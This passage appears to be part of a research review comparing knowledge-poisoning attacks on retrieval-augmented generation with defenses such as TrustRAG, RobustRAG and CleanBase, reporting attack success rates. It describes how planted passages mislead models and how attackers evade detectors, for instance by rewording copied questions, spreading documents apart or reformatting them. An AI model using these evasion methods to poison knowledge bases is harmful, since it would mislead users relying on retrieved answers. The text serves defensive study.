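Many attacks plant several texts per question, often written by the same model from the same request. Kim, Lee and Koo (2025), in *Rescuing the Unpoisoned*, measured an average cosine similarity of 0.976 among planted passages on MS MARCO, compared with 0.309 among genuine ones. TrustRAG and *SeCon-RAG* (2025) both rely on this pattern. TrustRAG starts from the retrieved passages, normally five:

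1. A clustering program splits their embeddings into two groups. TrustRAG deletes a group if its members are very similar in both meaning and wording.
2. The model writes a short passage from memory, compares it with the remaining passages, and drops those that conflict or look manipulative.
3. The model answers from its own knowledge or from the remaining passages, whichever it judges more reliable.

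The table shows PoisonedRAG's attack success rate (ASR) on Natural Questions with Llama 3.1 8B:

| Texts planted per question | No defense | Clustering only | Full TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 93% | 2% | 1% |
| 3 | 97% | 3% | 1% |
| 4 | 98% | 19% | 1% |
| 5 | 98% | 6% | 2% |

Clustering nearly stops the attack when there are two planted texts but not when there is one. A lone planted passage has no near-copy, so it usually ends up in a group with genuine passages. Zhou and colleagues report an F1 score, which combines the share of planted texts found with the share of deleted texts that were planted. It was 67 to 90 out of 100 with two planted texts and 2 to 10 with one, so detection probably didn't cause the drop from 73% to 50% in the table. With GPT-4o, clustering lowered the ASR of a single text by at most 4 points on any benchmark.

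This is partly deliberate, because the wording check in step 1 keeps mixed groups so that TrustRAG does not throw out genuine passages along with a planted one. When TrustRAG ran without that check, its F1 score for a single text rose to between 17 and 36, but it deleted about half of the genuine passages.

Protection against one document thus comes mainly from the model's parametric knowledge, as in AstuteRAG. AstuteRAG has no clustering step, yet it did about as well as TrustRAG against a single text. Its attack success rate was 11% on Natural Questions and 16% on HotpotQA, compared with 9% and 18% for TrustRAG. The paper's MS MARCO results for AstuteRAG exactly repeat another system's HotpotQA results, probably by mistake. Llama could answer 70% of the Natural Questions targets without retrieval, so this test suited both systems.

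*CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that a cluster detector loses its signal when there is only one poisoned document. On HotpotQA, again with Llama, CorruptRAG succeeded against TrustRAG 30.0% of the time with one document per question, but only 8.3% of the time with ten. The one-document rate also depended heavily on the model, and was 19.4% with GPT-5.4 mini and 3.5% with Claude Haiku 4.5.

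TrustRAG needs three model calls and takes about twice as long as ordinary RAG.

### RAGDefender: counting similar pairs

RAGDefender, the system in *Rescuing the Unpoisoned*, also works on the retrieved passages but makes no extra calls to a language model. It first estimates how many passages are planted. For questions that a single passage can answer, it splits the passages into two groups and picks five key terms. If more than half of the passages contain most of these terms, it treats the larger group as planted. Otherwise, it treats the smaller group as planted. For questions that need several passages, it counts those that are unusually similar to the rest.

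Given an estimate of N planted passages, the system lists the most similar pairs:

number of pairs = max(1, N(N − 1) / 2)

Each passage's score is the sum of its squared similarities in the listed pairs. The system deletes the N passages with the highest scores.

If N is 4, the list has six pairs, which is the number of pairs four planted passages form with one another. If N is 1, the list has one pair, whose two members have the same score, and the system deletes one of them. Suppose two genuine passages give a supplier's correct account number in similar words, while a planted passage gives a false one in different words. The genuine passages form the closest pair, so the system deletes one of them and keeps the planted passage. The clustering version always estimates at least one planted passage, so it deletes something even when nobody has attacked the system.

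In published tests, RAGDefender worked well against large attacks. With four planted passages for every genuine one, it cut the ASR on Natural Questions from 89% to 2% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Averaged over six models, the ASR was 5% with six planted passages per genuine one and 10% with equal numbers, so the defense worked slightly better against more planted text. The only test with a single planted passage gave an ASR of 20% on HotpotQA with Vicuna 7B, a small, old model. Kim and colleagues give no undefended rate for comparison.

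They report little harm to clean answers, with a 2% drop in accuracy for Gemini and no measurable change for the other models. Their figures for a heavy attack suggest that the system deletes more genuine passages than this implies. With 20 planted and five genuine passages, it estimated on average that 21.4 were planted, and it detected 94% of the planted ones, or 18.8. The other 2.6 deletions must have been genuine passages, although the one with the answer may usually have survived. RAGDefender took 0.77 seconds per question without a graphics processor, about a twelfth of RobustRAG's time in the same test.

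### RAGuard: each passage by itself

Cheng and colleagues score each passage separately, so their method does not need a cluster. Their system is called RAGuard but is unrelated to the 2026 paper of that name discussed earlier. It works as follows:

1. It retrieves 15 passages instead of the usual five, to bring in more genuine text.
2. It splits each passage in two and measures the perplexity of each part.
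3. It deletes a passage if the difference between the parts is unusually large in either direction, or if either part has an unusually high perplexity. The limits come from 1,000 passages sampled from the knowledge base.
4. It deletes passages that are unusually similar to the question.
5. It gives the model the five highest-ranked passages that remain.

Splitting the text helps because an optimized text often joins a garbled opening to a fluent false passage, and an average over the whole text can hide the garbled part. Without the split, the system missed 19% of PoisonedRAG texts on Natural Questions, compared with 3.8% for the full system.

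The paper reports correct answers instead of ASR. With five planted PoisonedRAG texts per question, the results were:

| Benchmark | Genuine texts deleted, no attack | Genuine texts deleted, under attack | Planted texts missed | Correct answers under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 4.3% | 2.8% | 3.8% | 99.9% |
| MS MARCO | 2.5% | 3.9% | 7.6% | 97.3% |
| HotpotQA | 6.3% | 9.9% | 5.9% | 98.8% |

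Without a defense, the system answered none of these questions correctly. The accuracies with the defense look too high. Ordinary RAG answered only 69 to 76% of Natural Questions targets correctly in Zhou and colleagues' tests, even without an attack, so the scoring here was probably more lenient. RAGuard added only a slight delay.

Two parts of the method also raise doubts. The limit for similarity to the question supposedly comes from the same random sample of 1,000 passages. But nearly all of those would be off topic, so any passage that ranks in the top 15 out of millions would exceed the limit, and the system would delete everything. The tested version presumably set this limit in another way. Cheng and colleagues also prove a minimum accuracy for k passages:

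accuracy ≥ 1 − exp(−ck), where c = x(½ − x)² / 3

Here x is the chance that a retrieved passage is planted and survives the filters. Since c is at most about 0.006, the formula never guarantees more than 3% accuracy with five passages.

RAGuard should in principle work about as well against one planted text as against the five used in all its main results. Its detection rates stayed largely stable when the researchers varied the number. RAGuard also detected even fluent planted texts, missing only 1 to 8% of those that GPT-4 paraphrased or, in a separate test, that people rewrote to look ordinary. It is unclear which signal RAGuard used to detect the human-written texts, since they should have had neither a garbled part nor unusual wording.

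### Copied questions and CamoDocs

The simplest detector did best against a single CorruptRAG document. Jung and colleagues deleted any retrieved document that contained a close copy of the user's question. In tests with three open-weight models and three benchmarks, this kept the attack success rates of CorruptRAG, PoisonedRAG and planted commands below 12%. It had little effect on clean accuracy, because genuine passages in these benchmarks rarely repeat a whole question. Forum threads and FAQ lists often do, so the filter could reduce accuracy more on a company's help pages.

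An attacker can evade a search for matching text by rewording the question copied into the poisoned document. Using a language model to detect paraphrases still limited the reworded attacks to a success rate of 6% to 8% on HotpotQA.

CamoDocs, an attack by Jung and colleagues, does not copy the question. It mixes false statements with harmless text on the topic and makes the documents for each question less similar to one another. It succeeded on 26 to 78% of questions against the detector for copied questions. On HotpotQA, its attack success rate across seven defenses averaged 62% with GPT-5.4 mini and 55% with Claude Haiku 4.5.

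All these results used ten documents per question. An attacker with only one document has no cluster to hide, so spreading documents apart would not help, but leaving a copied question out of the document still could.

Isolation Forest, a standard outlier detection method that finds isolated points, worked better against CorruptRAG's single short texts than against groups of PoisonedRAG texts. With Llama, CorruptRAG still succeeded on 20 to 53% of questions despite this defense.

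### Deleting useful documents

TrustRAG was the strongest of the seven defenses against CamoDocs, lowering its ASR to 9 to 29% with the open-weight models. To measure the cost, Jung and colleagues ran it without any attack on HotpotQA and on NeoQA, a benchmark about invented news events that a model cannot know from training:

| Benchmark | Passages deleted | Correct, ordinary RAG | Correct, TrustRAG | Correct, no retrieval |
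|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeoQA | 91.5% | 29.1% | 5.8% | 3.3% |
| HotpotQA | 12.8% | 49.1% | 43.7% | 37.2% |

On NeoQA, TrustRAG removed nearly all the benefit of retrieval, and changing the cluster threshold never raised accuracy above 12.6%. One likely reason is that articles about the same event resemble one another as closely as planted texts do. On HotpotQA, the model's parametric knowledge hid much of the damage. Cheng and colleagues also found that TrustRAG deleted 21 to 47% of genuine texts without an attack and 52 to 74% during one.

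*GuardRAG* (2026) shows how such deletions can happen in a newer clustering defense. For one question, the top ten passages included five planted ones naming Montgomery County and four genuine ones naming Lehigh County, the correct answer. The defense deleted all nine because their meanings overlapped, leaving the model with one irrelevant passage.

### Scanning everything or only the top-k

A detector can also scan the whole knowledge base before anyone asks a question. The difficulty is that almost every document is clean. Suppose a base of a million documents contains one poisoned document, and the detector wrongly flags 1% of clean ones:

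999,999 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000 clean documents flagged

Even if the detector is certain to flag the poisoned document, only about one flag in 10,000 is correct. A reviewer who spends one minute on each flag would need about 167 hours to check 10,000 of them.

Real detectors have the same problem. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanBase*, compared three on Natural Questions, which has 2.68 million documents. The table applies their error rates to the full collection and shows how many PoisonedRAG texts each detector missed:

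| Detector | Clean documents wrongly flagged | Planted texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard, which looks for commands | 35.9%, or about 962,000 | 3.8% |
| DataSentinel, which also looks for commands | 0.7%, or about 19,000 | 99.2% |
| CleanBase, which looks for groups of similar documents | 1.8%, or about 48,000 | 9.6% |

With five planted texts for each of 100 questions, CleanBase would flag about 450 planted documents along with those 48,000 clean ones. Deleting everything it flagged cut PoisonedRAG's attack success rate on HotpotQA from 97% to 6%. Jin and colleagues found that losing the clean documents hardly mattered, because others in the benchmark collections held the same information. A company wiki may have only one page with a supplier's account number, so deleting that page by mistake could remove the information entirely.

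CleanBase also flags documents only in groups of three or more that all resemble one another. It can therefore flag a lone planted document only if that document closely resembles two genuine ones that also resemble each other.

Checking only the top-k makes false alarms much rarer. A poisoned document must reach the top-k to do harm, and by then the retriever has excluded nearly all the clean documents. In the hypothetical company from the first section, 1,000 questions a day retrieve 5,000 passages if k is 5, and the poisoned document accounts for 20 of them. At the same 1% error rate, the detector wrongly flags about 50 passages a day. If it flags the poisoned document every time, 20 of the 70 flags are correct, compared with one flag in 10,000 for the full scan. If the system deletes flagged passages automatically, about 5% of ordinary questions lose at least one genuine passage.

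An operator can also check documents as they arrive. If people add 1,000 documents a day, a false-positive rate of 1% gives about ten false alarms, which one person can review. But checking whether a document copies a question or affects the answer requires knowing the question. Without it, the operator can check mainly a single new document's wording and the position of its embedding, and an attacker can make both look normal by writing an ordinary-looking page.

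## Comparing defenses in open and semi-open knowledge bases

Most of the defenses described so far come from papers that each chose their own attacks, models and questions, so the reported attack success rates can't be compared directly. A few studies have run the same attacks against several defenses in one system.

### Five attacks against five defenses

*DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) planted one document per question and compared its attack with four earlier ones. A DenialRAG document gives a false answer, names the correct one and invents a reason to reject it. In the paper's example, a season of *Chicago Fire* has 23 episodes, but the planted text gives 24 and claims that older lists counted a two-part finale as one episode.

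The other attacks were a single PoisonedRAG text, AuthChain, the rewritten CorruptRAG and PIA-direct, which pushes the false answer in the style of an instruction. The models came from Mistral, Meta, OpenAI and DeepSeek, and each received the top five passages. The team used 100 questions from each of three benchmarks, all of which the clean system had answered correctly. An attack succeeded if the response contained the false answer. Averaged over Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, the attack success rates (ASRs) without a defense were:

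| Model | PoisonedRAG | AuthChain | PIA-direct | CorruptRAG | DenialRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 67% | 85% | 49% | 77% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53% | 79% | 87% | 72% | 86% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51% | 73% | 87% | 80% | 85% |
| GPT-5-mini | 47% | 60% | 88% | 77% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 52% | 45% | 46% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 63% | 94% | 84% | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 38% | 55% | 79% | 40% |
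| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 43% | 44% | 37% | 52% | 52% |

Removing the denial from the DenialRAG text lowered its ASR by 17 points on average, while surrounding the full text with up to 19 genuine passages made little difference. But naming the correct answer may prompt a stronger model to check the claim against its parametric knowledge. DenialRAG's average ASR fell from 84% on the first four models in the table to 53% on the last four, while CorruptRAG's fell only from 77% to 65%. CorruptRAG claims that the fact has changed since the model's training, which the model cannot check from memory.

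PIA-direct's 94% against GPT-5.2 is surprising, because hidden instructions almost never worked in the search-agent tests described earlier. In this comparison, the text only had to change a short factual answer, which may look less suspicious than an instruction to promote a product.

The team then tested five defenses on six of the models, leaving out GPT-4o and GPT-5.5. InstructRAG, the only one not yet described, tells the model to explain how the documents support its answer and to judge whether they are any use. The table shows the average ASR left under each defense:

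| Defense | PoisonedRAG | AuthChain | PIA-direct | CorruptRAG | DenialRAG | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 67% | 74% | 74% | 76% | 69% |
| Reworded question | 49% | 64% | 73% | 71% | 67% | 65% |
| TrustRAG | 50% | 44% | 64% | 61% | 44% | 53% |
| InstructRAG | 30% | 40% | 30% | 42% | 47% | 38% |
| AstuteRAG | 31% | 40% | 26% | 39% | 47% | 37% |
| RobustRAG | 19% | 19% | 19% | 20% | 18% | 19% |

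RobustRAG had the lowest attack success rate, and the rate was nearly the same for every attack, as would be expected when each passage gets one vote. It did worse on HotpotQA (30%) than on Natural Questions (15%) or MS MARCO (11%), probably because few passages answer a HotpotQA question on their own, which leaves few votes from genuine passages to oppose the false answer.

The effectiveness of defenses that rely on the model's judgment varied widely between models. AstuteRAG cut the average ASR from 73% to 8% with GPT-5.2, but only from 46% to 43% with DeepSeek V4 Flash. InstructRAG cut the average ASR to 20% with GPT-5.2 but barely reduced it with Mistral 7B.

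Attack success rate (ASR) was the only measure, so a system that refused every question would have scored 0%, the best possible result. The samples are also small. Jung and colleagues found 100 questions per benchmark too few for a reliable evaluation and used 1,000.

*Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026) proposes a newer defense that was not in the comparison. It restricts which parts of the input the model can attend to, without removing any documents, and reportedly outperforms earlier defenses against a single planted document.

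### The 2025 benchmark of 13 attacks

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), from the group that designed CorruptRAG, is a broader comparison using older models. It covers 13 attacks and seven defenses. Seven of the attacks promote a false answer, three force a refusal, and three force a refusal only when the question contains a trigger. Most results come from GPT-4o-mini, released in 2024. The other models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are now several generations old.

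These attackers planted several texts per question, enough to fill all five places in the HotpotQA results. On Natural Questions, the averages were:

| Defense | ASR, seven false-answer attacks | Correct answers under those attacks | ASR, three refusal attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 14% | 77% |
| Reworded question | 79% | 12% | 80% |
| Perplexity filter | 78% | 14% | 79% |
| Filter for unusually long embeddings | 78% | 14% | 78% |
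| AstuteRAG | 52% | 40% | 3% |
| InstructRAG | 50% | 45% | 2% |
| RobustRAG | 27% | 43% | 25% |
| TrustRAG | 4% | 71% | 1% |

The two simple anomaly filters had no effect. TrustRAG did best in this benchmark, although it came fourth of five in the DenialRAG study. With GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, the rewritten CorruptRAG had an ASR of 4% against TrustRAG in this benchmark and 66% in the DenialRAG study. The difference in write budget probably explains much of the gap, since TrustRAG's clustering rarely catches a lone document. The scoring also differed. Zhang's team asked a judge model whether the response matched the attacker's answer, whereas Zhurekbay's team counted any response that contained it.

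TrustRAG provided protection, but in many settings its accuracy was more than 20% below that of an ordinary system that nobody had attacked. According to the logs, it often deleted every retrieved text, even when all of them were genuine.

Zhang and colleagues also added correct texts to the collections. With 5 added texts per target question, the rewritten CorruptRAG's ASR on Natural Questions fell from 88% to 50%. With 30, it fell to 20% on Natural Questions but was still 44% on MS MARCO. Each added text opened with the target question, which also helped push planted texts out of the top five.

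For some attacks, a retrieval setting mattered more than any defense. Phantom succeeded on 97% of questions when the retriever used the dot product and on none when it used cosine similarity.

### What a lower attack success rate hides

A defense can stop some attacks and cause new wrong answers elsewhere. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, therefore saved four responses to each question: with and without planted text, and with and without the defense. They calculated

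net reduction = attacks prevented − attacks introduced

One test used a single PoisonedRAG text per question on HotpotQA, with Llama 3 8B. Adding TrustRAG removed the attacker's answer from 20 of 100 responses and introduced it into 20 others, so the attack success rate (ASR) stayed at 60%. The researchers then read all 40 pairs of responses and found that 16 of the 20 removals were genuine preventions, but only 6 of the 20 new successes were genuine. The other 14 responses mentioned the false answer while questioning or rejecting it.

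They also had a judge model decide whether each response endorsed the attacker's answer. The ranking of the defenses changed:

| Defense | HotpotQA, contains the false answer | HotpotQA, endorses it | Natural Questions, contains it | Natural Questions, endorses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 35% | 64% | 42% |
| RobustRAG, adapted | 60% | 34% | 42% | 20% |
| Warning about unreliable evidence | 72% | 61% | 70% | 55% |
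| TrustRAG, adapted | 60% | 11% | 46% | 7% |

The judge was uncertain about 9 to 13% of the responses in each case. Even so, the results suggest that the DenialRAG study's 53% for TrustRAG, which was based on text matching, may be much too high. They also show that a simple warning can backfire, at least with a small model.

A response that avoids the false answer may still be useless. For 147 of 200 clean HotpotQA questions, the judge could not tell whether TrustRAG's response was correct. On 200 clean Natural Questions queries, the undefended system answered 92 correctly. The adapted RobustRAG kept 56 of those correct answers and lost 17, and the other 19 were uncertain. On one clean set of 200 questions, it abstained on 86 before combining any answers.

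Dahal and Xiong also tested detectors that make the system refuse to answer when the retrieval scores look unusual. One, which measures the gap between scores, caught 59 of 60 successful attacks on HotpotQA when each question had one planted text, but none of 96 when each had five. A single text that copies the question scores far above the genuine passages, whereas five such texts fill the results and score alike. TrustRAG's clustering has the opposite weakness. But the gap detector caught only half of the single-text attacks on Natural Questions, and an attacker could probably evade it by matching the question less closely. Even when it stops an attack, the user gets no answer.

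The study's last test used planted text meant to work only when combined with a genuine passage. For example, a genuine page might name the firm that supplies a part, while a planted page gives a false address for that firm. Someone ordering the part would need both pages to arrive at the false address. Of 311 such attempts on HotpotQA, 27 produced the attacker's answer, but only seven of those needed both passages. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model produced no cases that needed both. TrustRAG stopped six of the seven, but the total number of responses with the attacker's answer rose from 27 to 37.

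### Rival attackers in open knowledge bases

Several attackers, such as competing sellers or both sides of an election, may target the same subject on the open web. *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven attack methods against each other on Natural Questions, each using five documents per question to promote a different false answer.

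Most attacks succeeded far less often against rivals than alone. PoisonedRAG's attack success rate fell from 74% alone to 8% in contests with varying numbers of rivals. The rate for GASLITE, which is especially good at getting its text retrieved, fell from 87% to 58%.

Competition between attackers does not make the user safer. In one test of two competing attacks, a version of PoisonedRAG optimized for the retriever won on 57% of questions and AdvDecoding won on 30%. Together they misled the system on up to 87% of questions, about as often as the stronger attack did alone (84%).

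TrustRAG cut PoisonedRAG's attack success rate without rivals from 74% to 5%, but GASLITE's only from 87% to 80%. RobustRAG gave almost no protection against PoisonedRAG, because five planted documents can fill the top five results and leave no votes from genuine documents.

If each rival attacker could plant only one document, competition might help a voting defense. If the top five passages included two correct ones and three that each supported a different false answer, the correct answer would win with two votes against one for each false answer. The defense tests did not cover this case because they used five documents per attacker.

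### A list of approved documents

Researchers have tested company knowledge bases far less. The closest example is a master's thesis on a curated collection. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) describes an assistant for UK building regulations built with LightRAG, which retrieves both text chunks and descriptions from an automatically built graph. Five planted passages per question made the assistant give a false value, such as the wrong width for an escape stair, on 33 of 150 questions (22%).

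The thesis tested three checks in every combination. The first admits text only from documents on an approved list, the second compares relations in the graph with verified facts, and the third tests whether the cited evidence supports the answer. Every combination that included the third check refused 69 to 80% of the poisoned questions but lowered accuracy on clean data by up to 74 points. The approved list caused no measurable loss of accuracy in the main setup, although a variant that handled the graph differently lost 32 points.

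The list blocked chunks from unlisted documents, but it didn't block descriptions the graph had already derived from those documents, which carried no record of their source. In a test by He, the wording of a legitimate amendment still reached the model in 14 of 16 measurable cases after the amendment was removed from the list. Poisoned text also reached the model through these descriptions. An operator therefore has to apply the list before indexing, when no derived descriptions exist yet.

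### Matching defenses to sources

Different defenses suit the three kinds of store. In the tables below, "measured" means that a study tested the point directly, often in only one system.

| | Open web and Wikipedia | Company files | Agent memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the authors known? | Inferred: often only as account names | Inferred: usually, unless someone steals an account | Measured: in one audit, the system had created 96% of entries unprompted |
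| Do independent correct sources exist? | Measured: about 30% of Google results directly contained the answer | Inferred: often one page holds the fact | Inferred: often one record holds the fact |
| Is rollback possible? | Measured: half of Wikipedia reverts came within five minutes | Measured: Copilot dropped a deleted file's figures in about a minute, but copies can remain | Measured: it worked in small tests, but few published systems offer it |
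| What does a wrong deletion cost? | Measured: little in benchmark collections, where other texts held the same facts | Inferred: possibly the only copy of a fact | Measured: in a small simulation, deleting all derived copies also lost a correct allowance |
| What does delay cost? | Inferred: little in a long research report, more in a chat | Inferred: little before a payment, more in routine questions | Inferred: little before an irreversible action, more at every step of a task |

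The next table sets the three defenses against the same stores:

| Defense | Open web and Wikipedia | Company files | Agent memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Measured: weighting by search rank raised accuracy from 45% to 64% with a false passage in first place | Measured: an approved list cost no measurable accuracy in one setup, but missed graph descriptions | Measured: purging by source scored highest in PurgeBench, but missed poison in trusted memories |
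| Agreement | Measured: RobustRAG cut the average ASR of five single-document attacks from 69% to 19% | Inferred: weak when only one page holds the fact | Measured: comparing memories left an ASR of 4 to 42%, depending on how many the system compared |
| Anomaly detection | Measured: a perplexity filter did nothing, while a score-gap detector caught half to nearly all single-text attacks | Inferred: reviewing new files is feasible, but plausible false ones would pass | Measured: content detectors did barely better than no cleanup in PurgeBench |

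Defenses that check whether documents agree have the best evidence on open sources, where a fact often appears on several independent pages. For company files, provenance is the more natural starting point, because the company already controls who can save them and few independent documents cover the same fact. In agent memory, tracking provenance also makes it possible to clean up poisoned entries.

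The results for TrustRAG and AstuteRAG on Wikipedia questions are a poor guide to company files, because both rely on parametric knowledge.

### Attackers who know the defense

Zhurekbay's team assumed that the attacker did not know which defense was active, which favors filters in particular. Yu and colleagues argue that any method that must detect poison before the model reads it is fragile, since an attacker can optimize the text to look normal.

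*TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a system that combines all three kinds of defense. The system screens each new document for suspicious features, reranks the retrieved documents partly by provenance, and has three models from different companies vote on the answer. Against ordinary PoisonedRAG texts in the full Natural Questions collection, it cut the attack success rate from 79% to 1%.

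The researchers then changed only the formatting of the planted documents, so that they had plausible titles and no longer opened with an exact copy of the question. All 500 documents passed the screening. The attack success rate rose to 62%, compared with 56% for the same attack on an undefended system.

The later stages failed together because they relied on the same poisoned evidence. All three models read the same retrieved documents, so their votes were not independent even though the models came from different companies. Their agreement reached 0.96 in a test where the attack succeeded almost every time. Mohanty and colleagues also varied the share of planted text and found an attack success rate of 13% when one of the five retrieved documents was planted, and 42% when two were.

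Other combinations held up better, but under narrower tests. The informed attacker in *SilentRetrieval* gained little but was not tested against the vote. ReliabilityRAG withstood the only wording tested that was designed to mislead its checker. In He's thesis, an attacker who knew the defenses gained nothing, but the system refused most poisoned questions, which left little to gain.

The earlier tests of agent memory against informed attackers covered defenses only one at a time. One of these defenses, stricter instructions, held up far better with GPT-5.5 than with Kimi K2.6.

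RobustRAG's guarantee holds even against fully informed attackers, but only for a minority of short-answer questions. If a company relies on provenance and accepts documents only from approved authors, an attacker who knows this has reason to take over one of those authors' accounts. None of the combined defenses above was tested against that attack.
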